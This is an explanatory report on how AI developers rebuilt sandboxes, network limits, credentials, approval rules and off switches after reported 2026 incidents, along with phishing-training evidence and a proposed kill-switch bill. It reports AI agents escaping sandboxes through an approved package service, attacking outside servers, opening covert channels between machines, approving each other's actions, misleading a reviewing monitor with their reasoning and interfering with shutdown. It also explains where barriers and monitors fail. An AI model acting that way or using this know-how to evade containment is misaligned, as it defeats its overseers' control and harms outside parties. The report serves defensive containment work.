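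GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true, and still tried to deliver harmful code in about a third of them. A model that suspects only that its surroundings are fake can use that as an excuse to attack, whereas suspecting a test of its conduct would give it a reason to behave well.

That makes Astra's score hard to interpret. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra respected boundaries better than Sol. Astra might behave better on an internet it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that its attacks were outside the task's scope even within the simulation. They also advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model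 called its surroundings simulated, since Mythos 5 said the same of a real person.

Some evidence supports the training explanation. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 declined to attack, they mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of scope, as a model with better values would. Anthropic had also shown in September that extra training on respecting boundaries reduced biased reasoning. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might well give the same reasons, so the models' stated reasons don't distinguish between the two explanations.

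An experiment could distinguish them by comparing models trained with and without such exercises, in situations that neither believes to be a test. Anthropic is better placed to run it than AISI because Anthropic controls the training, while AISI has said that it lacks the necessary information. The situations would be hard to build. AISI is still trying to make its simulations realistic enough to compare models fairly, and models have been getting better at telling simulations from real use.

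## How sandboxes were rebuilt after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's models left their sandboxes in July 2026 through a package service that OpenAI had approved. Over the next three months, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each paused some work and changed how they contain models. OpenAI announced its first changes on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave a fuller plan in its technical report on the incident. AISI described its new test environment on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had explained in May how it contains Claude in its products, and on August 31 it reported changes to its hacking tests.

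The three organisations had different faults to repair. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and the company that tested Claude for Anthropic had connected it by mistake. All three now combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system, which security engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI assumes in its plan that an agent may take over any single sandbox, service or machine, perhaps through a flaw nobody knows about yet, and requires the rest of the system to stay secure if that happens.

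### Virtual machines in place of containers

Before July, OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticised OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in early July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

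OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from a model to run in sandboxes built on virtual machines, so that the code no longer shares a kernel with its host. It applies the same rule to software that only processes a model's output. This is sensible because a malicious file can compromise the program that opens it, which is how agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

A virtual machine alone is not enough to contain an agent. OpenAI's containers already ran inside virtual machines, and in July two agents took full control of theirs. In a test by the security company Trail of Bits, quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), the model GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine so often that the tester had no doubt left. The tester blamed the number of features that an attacker can probe, including harmless-looking ones such as a simulated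 display. A virtual machine meant for agents should therefore have as few features as the task allows.

AISI's incident was no test of its virtual machines, because no agent tried to break out of them.

Anthropic chooses a sandbox for each product based on who uses it. Its chatbot runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. Claude Code works on a programmer's computer inside a lighter sandbox, since Anthropic expects programmers to understand most of the commands they approve. Claude Cowork's users mostly can't judge such commands, so Anthropic runs it in a virtual machine whose limits apply whatever the user approves.

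Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms, but Anthropic enforces only two of them from outside the machine's kernel. Those two should still work even if an agent gains full control inside the machine. Anthropic does not count on the other four in that case, so it keeps them small. Where each control runs therefore matters when comparing sandboxes, because very few controls may still work once an agent has taken over the machine.

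A barrier also has to be in place before the software reads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers told Anthropic about flaws in Claude Code. Three of them arose because the program processed material from a folder before the user had said whether to trust that folder. Anthropic fixed those three by making the program wait for the user's answer.

### No outbound access unless somebody grants it

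An operator can restrict outbound access by listing forbidden destinations or permitted ones. A list of forbidden destinations fails whenever its writers overlook something. With a list of permitted destinations, an oversight usually leaves the agent with too little access, and someone soon notices because the task stops working. Claude Code's sandbox permits only approved destinations and starts with no network access.

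OpenAI's agents already had no direct internet access in July, but the ban did not cover what OpenAI calls transitive access, in which a sandbox reaches the internet through another system that has a connection. The August plan forbids both kinds of access for high-risk work and enforces the ban with two separate barriers, one in the sandbox and one in the cluster, the group of machines that runs the sandboxes. The cluster's barrier is meant to hold even if an agent has taken over its sandbox completely. OpenAI also added controls to stop a sandbox or a hijacked service from changing its own network limits.

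Agents still need information from the web for many tasks. In the August plan, high-risk work could use only a web cache, which supplies stored copies of pages. OpenAI could let other research fetch live pages case by case. A cache protects outside systems only if it does not forward requests to them. In May 2026, agents had used OpenAI's earlier cache to create material on Hugging Face's site and set up a relay there to other websites.

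OpenAI tightened the rule again after a lapse in September. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot because OpenAI had misconfigured a service that looks up internet addresses, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). The access was limited, but the August plan was supposed to have closed such indirect routes. OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models, and in October it announced that such training would have no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement "an offline world". Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that the models work with a cached web instead.

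AISI also tightened its controls on internet access before resuming its tests, and Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. By late 2026, all three had therefore decided that the connections they had allowed were too risky for at least some of their work.

### How an approved service extends the sandbox

Any entry on a sandbox's allowlist may be a program with its own network connections. Suppose a sandbox is allowed to contact only three services, which store test files, record results, and fetch software from the internet. None of them is a public website, but if a flaw in the software-fetching service lets users choose what it fetches, the sandbox can reach any site that service can.

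An agent in a sandbox can therefore potentially reach everything on the allowlist, plus everything it could reach by taking over something on the list. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains OpenAI's escape this way. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, pointed out that many companies have the same arrangement on the machines that automatically build and test their software. Their allowlists were mostly meant to stop data from leaving, and few of the people who wrote them had reason to ask what would happen if the code inside attacked an approved service.

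A service can also extend what a sandbox allows even if the service has no flaw. Anthropic had to let Claude Cowork reach a certain address, and files left through it because it accepted uploads to any customer's account, not just the user's. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it permits everything the destination can do. To fix the gap, Anthropic added a checkpoint that inspects requests to the address and passes only those carrying the current session's token, so an attacker's key no longer works there.

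Anthropic learned from this case to be wary of software it writes itself. The widely used isolation tools in its products had been dependable, but a filter written by its own engineers failed. Security researchers have attacked the common tools for years, and the tools' makers have fixed the flaws that were found, while a new component has not been tested this way. But widely used software can fail too, as when OpenAI's agents escaped through a commercial product that many companies run.

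OpenAI's remedy is to isolate, restrict or replace every service that high-risk work can still reach, and it has removed some shared services altogether. Removing them also makes it harder for agents to find one another, because a service that many sandboxes can write to can become a message board, as the package service did. For operators who need to keep such a service, GitLab recommends four measures:

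- block the functions that a sandbox never needs, such as those for administrators;
- let the service itself contact only the few sites it fetches from;
- watch for traffic that departs from its usual monotonous pattern;
- protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as carefully as one that faces the internet.

Limiting what the service itself can contact is probably the most valuable of these, because it still helps after an agent has taken over the service. It would not be enough alone, since public software collections also accept new packages, and Mythos 5 harmed outsiders by publishing one. The service should therefore be able to download from such a collection but not upload to it. Operators who copy the necessary packages in advance do not need a live connection, but they have to keep the copies up to date.

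### Why the layers have to be independent

A simple calculation shows how much protection a second and third barrier add, and how easily an operator can lose it. The numbers are invented because none of the three organisations has given failure rates for its barriers.

Three mediocre barriers can together make a good one if they fail independently. If an agent has to get past all three and each fails once in 20 attempts, the chance that they all fail in the same attempt is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000.

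Now suppose that one shared service controls all three barriers, so whoever controls the service can open them all. If the service also fails once in 20 attempts, the agent escapes about once in 20 attempts, and three barriers give the operator almost no more protection than one. In general, if each barrier fails with probability *p* and the shared service with probability *s*, the chance of escape is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*³. The table uses the same three barriers and changes only the reliability of the service.

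| The shared service fails | The agent gets out |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 time in 8,000 |
| 1 time in 8,000 | about 1 time in 4,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | about 1 time in 890 |
| 1 time in 20 | about 1 time in 20 |

Even a shared service 50 times as reliable as each barrier makes escape about nine times as likely as it would be without one. An operator with several decent barriers usually gains more by finding and removing what they have in common than by adding another. OpenAI's package service was one such common point. Every sandbox trusted it, and it was beyond the network control that had blocked the direct connection.

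A one-in-8,000 chance of escape per attempt also adds up when many agents try. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in July. If each had made one independent attempt against these three barriers, the chance of at least one escape would have been about 14%. With ten attempts each, it would have been about 78%. In July one success was enough, because the successful agent could tell the others. Anthropic has measured a similar effect for prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

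A real barrier has a flaw that the agent can find or it does not, and an agent that has found one can normally use it again, so failures are also not random. Three copies of the same product may share the same flaw, which is why Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2017 that developers combine different kinds of tools. Even then, independence is hard to confirm from documentation alone, because barriers from different makers may still run on the same processors or depend on settings that the same engineer entered.

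Repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice them. OpenAI's plan adds alarms for attempts to get round the network limits, decoys that no legitimate program would touch, and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning. AISI now watches its tests as they run, which it did not do in July. Anthropic built a detector for models that aggressively probe their surroundings or unexpectedly reach the internet. The detector can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

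### Using models to attack the barriers

It is hard to tell from a diagram whether barriers are independent, so the natural check is to attack them. In its August plan, OpenAI was still developing tools to do this with its own models. By October, it had run a large campaign in which its strongest models attacked the environments built to hold them.

The Hacker News reported that the agents escaped from virtual machines and found new routes to the internet through the services that handle measurements, logs and sign-ins. These are the kind of supporting services that the August plan had promised to harden. The agents also found a critical, previously unknown flaw in Brotli, Google's widely used compression library, and several projects have since released fixes.

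In another test, OpenAI told agents in separate virtual machines to exchange secret test data without a network connection or a shared file. They did it through the processor hardware the machines shared, which is the kind of covert channel Lampson described in 1973. This is much less dangerous than a route to the internet, because the agents had to cooperate and both were still inside their sandboxes. But it shows that two sandboxes can share hardware that lets agents communicate, even when they look separate in every setting the operator controls.

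Some of these tests gave the agents an advantage. One assumed they had already taken over the host machine, so its result does not mean that an agent starting from an ordinary sandbox would have escaped. The assumption is still useful because operators need to test whether a second barrier works after the first has failed.

OpenAI judged its strengthened controls good enough to resume training on October 1. The campaign is good evidence that using models to attack the barriers uncovers flaws the designers missed. It is weaker evidence that the repaired barriers are secure, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents did not find, and next year's models will probably find more.

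The September lapse accidentally tested the August measures. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was a great improvement on July, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

Published plans tend to mix finished work with intentions. OpenAI's technical report lists decoys that the company was still adding, and test-halting tools that it was still developing, under the heading "Changes made". Some later announcements cover only future work. OpenAI said on November 2 that it was planning another round of attacks on its own defences with the security firm Cathedral. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it proposed requiring developers to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it.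 It hopes these documents will eventually match the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which use evidence to argue that a system's risks are acceptable.

The table separates the measures by how far they had got.

| Measure | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's virtual machines and network barriers | In use; OpenAI's models found ways through, and OpenAI strengthened them |
| OpenAI's ban on live internet access in training its strongest models | In force |
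| OpenAI's attacks on its barriers with its own models | One large campaign reported; computing power reserved for more |
| OpenAI's tests with Cathedral | Planned |
| OpenAI's safety documents for each major training run | Proposed; framework still in preparation |
| AISI's internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests | In place, according to AISI |
| Anthropic's detector for escape attempts | In use before tests with outside partners resumed |
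| Anthropic's instructions telling models the sandbox's limits | Measured with Siren; large reduction in attempts to reach outside |

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release. Engineers could use the results to tell whether a new model is more inclined than the last to look for a way to escape. The results cannot show that a real sandbox is secure, because Siren's sandboxes are deliberately vulnerable.

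Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that built the barriers. AISI had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. On October 16 two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, recommended independent testing as well as stronger sandboxes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called this the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments for AI tests, but developers are free to ignore it. The Australian government followed on November 12 with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which warns testers not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. This advice is especially relevant to hacking tests because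 testers often switch those safeguards off.

### What the new designs cost

Stricter containment makes some tests less realistic. A model without the internet access that AISI's agents had may fail at something it could do in the real world, which would lead the tester to underestimate its abilities.

An offline copy of the web restores some of the realism, but any task that depends on a page missing from the copy becomes impossible, like the one that led an OpenAI agent to probe the package service in May. Designers who remove internet access therefore have to find and remove such tasks, or tell the agent that it may give up. Models trained entirely in simulated environments may also learn to assume that everything is simulated, as Anthropic suspects happened with Claude. Nobody has yet shown that offline training makes this habit worse.

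Research also slowed down. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it again. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also still had to move a significant amount of work with the Astra models to the new environments, starting with safety research. WDEZ reported that Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks". AISI took about two months to resume most of its evaluations.

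OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. Attacking its own barriers to test them takes additional computing power, and OpenAI has said only that it reserved a "substantial" amount for this. In products, some of the drawbacks fall on customers. A full virtual machine takes longer to start than a container, and at first any failure during start-up made Claude Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the program that directs the agent outside the virtual machine and now runs only code inside it, so that Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. It considers the loss of security minimal. Customers' security teams cannot use their own tools to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can now collect its activity records afterwards, but this is less useful than watching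 live.

Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to refuse expensive containment. OpenAI did accept delays to its most valuable work, but only after its agents had broken into another company. Competition still gives every developer a reason to loosen the rules later. Customers want agents to be capable as well as safe, and *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security companies are already looking for ways to control agents beyond traditional sandboxes without making the agents less useful. OpenAI says it will keep its training offline until alignment, monitoring and the security of the internet itself have improved enough to justify wider access. It has not published a measure of how much improvement that would take.

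## Access controls for when a person is deceived or a credential stolen

A stronger sandbox gives little protection once an employee has typed a password into a fake page or approved an impostor's request. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre assumes in its phishing guidance that some deceptive messages will succeed. It recommends keeping such messages from reaching staff, helping staff recognise and report them, limiting the damage from those that work, and responding quickly. Many organisations rely on training to help staff recognise and report the messages, but the evidence that training works is poor.

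### How little training changed at a hospital system

UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month between January and October 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses their clicks.

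Employees in the training groups were about 9.5% less likely to click, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. Which email they received mattered far more. A message about a suspended email account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the experiment, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

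Employees saw the training only if they clicked. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. The hospital system also required a yearly security course, but people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

More encouragingly, employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later than those who left it unfinished. They may have been more careful people to begin with, though Ho and colleagues found no such improvement among those who finished a plain page of advice.

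The experiment covered a single organisation, counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and did not measure whether training makes people report suspicious emails. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) measured both clicks and reports among 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm, and found that training had no significant effect on either. But in 36% to 55% of the campaigns, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked, so a security team that acts on the first report has a fair chance of limiting the damage.

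Training, if it helps at all, may work mainly as a reminder. Lain (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that employees rarely read the training material and that the benefit came from reminding them periodically of the threat. Ho and colleagues concluded that an organisation with limited money would probably gain more from technical measures than from training. Examples include hardware sign-in keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

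### Why somebody will probably make a mistake

Suppose a deceptive message reaches all 100 employees of a laboratory, and each independently has a 2% chance of falling for it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 87%.

Training as effective as San Diego's would lower each person's chance from 2% to about 1.8%, and the laboratory's from 87% to about 84%. Even training that halved each person's chance would leave the laboratory's at 63%.

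Reducing the number of people whose mistakes matter helps more. If only five employees hold the permission the attacker needs, the chance that at least one falls for the message is about 10%. This is a strong argument for least privilege, but it depends on the message fooling fairly few people. If it worked on 31% of people, roughly the share who clicked on the vacation email, the chance for a group of five would be about 84%. Fewer people give away a password than click a link, so 84% is pessimistic, but it still gives an organisation a reason to limit the damage each of the five could do.

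### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

Least privilege applies to agents as well as employees. Anthropic observes that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change it. Claude Cowork can similarly open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for writing without deleting.

The phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 succeeded partly because the agent could access the employee's own cloud credentials. Anthropic said that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. If the agent had held only a separate credential for its task, the attacker could have stolen only that credential. Cowork takes roughly this approach. It gives each session its own token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

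The credential that agents shared on OpenAI's package service gave them both their message board and a starting point for obtaining administrator rights. Sharing a credential also makes an incident harder to handle, because investigators cannot tell from the credential alone which agent used it, and revoking it interrupts the work of every agent that uses it.

A credential should also expire soon after the task ends. An agent could use the 14 Hugging Face credentials it found in a public dataset only because they still worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 9 the rebuilt package service issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

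Expiry protects well against old credentials left lying around. It protects less against an agent that steals a fresh one. Software can do a lot of damage in the hour before a token expires, so the token's permissions then matter more than its lifetime.

### Sign-in that works only on the genuine site

A password works for anyone who knows it, and a deceived employee can tell it to somebody else. NIST, the US standards institute, states that passwords "are not phishing-resistant". A temporary code from a phone has the same weakness, because an employee can be tricked into typing it into a fake site.

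Security keys and passkeys remove this weakness. A security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone. A passkey is the same kind of credential stored on the phone or computer itself. Both work as follows:

1. When the employee registers with a site, the device creates two mathematically linked keys for that site. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key secret.
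2. Each time the employee signs in, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the site it is connected to, and asks the device for a key that belongs to that address.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the random number together with the address, usually after the employee touches it or enters a PIN.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the number and the address are its own.

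On a fake site, the browser finds no key for the address, so the sign-in fails even if the employee believes the site is real. The employee can't read the private key out over the telephone because it is stored only on the device. A signature made for one site doesn't work on another, and the new random number for each sign-in prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature.

Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4* describes this property as "verifier name binding" and names an alternative, channel binding, which ties the sign-in to one encrypted connection. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets requirements for three levels of assurance, the highest of which requires phishing-resistant sign-in. In 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged all organisations to adopt such methods.

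An attacker's easiest remaining target is often the recovery procedure for people who have lost their security key. If a help desk restores access for anyone with a plausible story, or the site still accepts a password as a fallback, requiring a key protects very little. Some passkeys also sync between a person's devices through an online account, which makes that account worth attacking. NIST does not accept synced passkeys at its highest authentication assurance level.

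Secure sign-in also can't protect an employee who is deceived after signing in, as happened in Anthropic's exercise. Agents work without a person present to touch a security key, so they usually carry a stored token that a thief could copy. Narrow permissions and early expiry are therefore more important for agents than for the people who run them.

### Two approvers and one message

For the most dangerous actions, such as copying a model's weights or widening an agent's permissions, an organisation can require approval from two named employees. If each again has a 2% chance of falling for a deceptive request, and they judge it independently, the chance that both approve it is 1 in 2,500.

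The two approvers may not judge independently. A message that deceives the first may also deceive the second, or the second may assume that the first has checked it. The chance that both approve is the 2% chance that the first is deceived, multiplied by the chance that the second also approves once the first has.

| Chance that the second approver falls for it once the first has | Both approve |
|---|---|
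| 2% (independent judgement) | 1 time in 2,500 |
| 10% | 1 time in 500 |
| 50% | 1 time in 100 |
| 100% | 1 time in 50 |

A second approver who always follows the first adds delay but no protection. The organisation can do better by giving the approvers different things to check. One could call the requester on a number already on file while the other examines what the change would do. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

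The list of possible approvers also has to be short. If any two of the laboratory's 100 employees could approve a request, and the message went to all of them, the chance that at least two fell for it would be about 60%, even if each judged it independently. With five possible approvers, it would be about 0.4%.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the policy institute RAND, applies similar reasoning to model weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the second professionals looking for easy targets, and the third criminal groups and insiders. The fourth is meant to stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and the fifth their top-priority operations. The report also advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give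 fewer people access.

An agent working inside a developer's network resembles an insider, so RAND's third level is probably the lowest that fits the containment problem. The comparison is loose because RAND had human attackers in mind. In July, OpenAI's agents ran as 1,200 copies that shared their discoveries, which a human insider can't do.

Developers have adopted some of these measures. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its more dangerous models and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The limit on speed is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. Weights are very large files, so a thief who has deceived both approvers still needs time to copy them,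 which gives the security team time to notice.

Agents must not be able to approve one another's requests. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper agent's report more than raw data, simply because the report came from an agent working with it. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. A safer system would accept permission only through a channel that agents can read but not write to.

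### Reviewing code independently

Unlike most other forms of two-person approval, code review lets the reviewer judge the code without believing anything its author says. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's harmful change could judge it this way.

A project loses some of this protection if it counts approvals without examining them. One agent can open several accounts, so only approvals from people already known to the project should count. An approval should also lapse if the author changes the code afterwards. Neither rule helps much if the reviewer reads only the description, as busy reviewers sometimes do.

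Companies increasingly use AI models as reviewers too. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code catches about 83% of the actions that overstep the agent's task before they run, which is useful as an additional check but still lets about one in six through. An AI reviewer can also be misled if it reads the first model's explanation. When Anthropic's monitor reviewed the PyPI attack, Mythos 5's reasoning misled it, so the review added almost nothing, much as in the last row of the table of approvers.

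### Keeping the off switch out of reach

An off switch is outside a model's permissions if it runs on machines the model can't reach and uses credentials that no model holds. The models in Palisade's experiments could interfere with their shutdown because the mechanism was in the environment where they were allowed to run commands. The Berkeley team likewise gave its models control over a colleague's server. Denying models this access doesn't make them more willing to stop, but their willingness matters less when the operator stops the computers directly instead of asking the model.

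The operator has to both stop the model and close its sandbox. A model normally runs outside its sandbox, so closing the sandbox leaves the model running, and stopping the model may leave its programs running in the sandbox. The operator also has to revoke the model's credentials, which otherwise keep working, and remove whatever the agent has stored, since material left by earlier agents helped one of OpenAI's models regain administrator access in July.

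Somebody must then decide to use the switch, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff thought using it was unnecessary. Under OpenAI's August plan, monitors that read the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The June responders had traced their alarm to a real cause, so this rule would have required them to stop the test.

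A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took 13 hours to go from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access. It may be too slow for more capable models, and OpenAI is working on two ways to shorten it. One is a tool that halts every test of a given kind, or every test using a given agent, across the company. The other ends a test automatically if the people on call do not answer.

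Automatic shutdown removes the risk that an agent deceives or outlasts the person responsible for stopping it, but it can fail, as OpenAI's did during the September lapse. Operators therefore need to practise stopping agents, as Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2017 for outside supervision.

The two-person rule should apply to restarting a test, but one worried employee should be able to stop it alone. A mistaken restart may let an agent out, as happened at OpenAI in July, while a mistaken stop wastes time and computing power. In its plan, OpenAI promises to decide who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it, but it does not yet name them.

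### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law requires developers to keep a working off switch, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require one for systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

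These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
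- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the department determined that such an incident had happened, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would verify that the company had obeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

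The sponsors cite the escape at OpenAI as a reason for the bill, yet the bill might not apply to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the break-in wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the outcome is uncertain. The same doubt applies to AISI's incident. Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) reports that Lieu said this incident made passing the bill more urgent.

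The bill also does not require the switch to be outside the model's reach. A company could satisfy the wording with a shutdown program that its own agents had permission to change. The department would have to publish voluntary standards within 180 days, which could address this, but companies could ignore them.

The best argument for the bill is procedural. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department export-control order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill would let officials order a slowdown or suspend particular users first. That would be an improvement for products already in public use, because an abrupt shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power companies that depend on them.

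In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. The Senate may be a harder obstacle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Senator John Kennedy was planning his own bill to require a shutdown mechanism, and that senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. If Lieu's bill lapses, he can reintroduce it in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.
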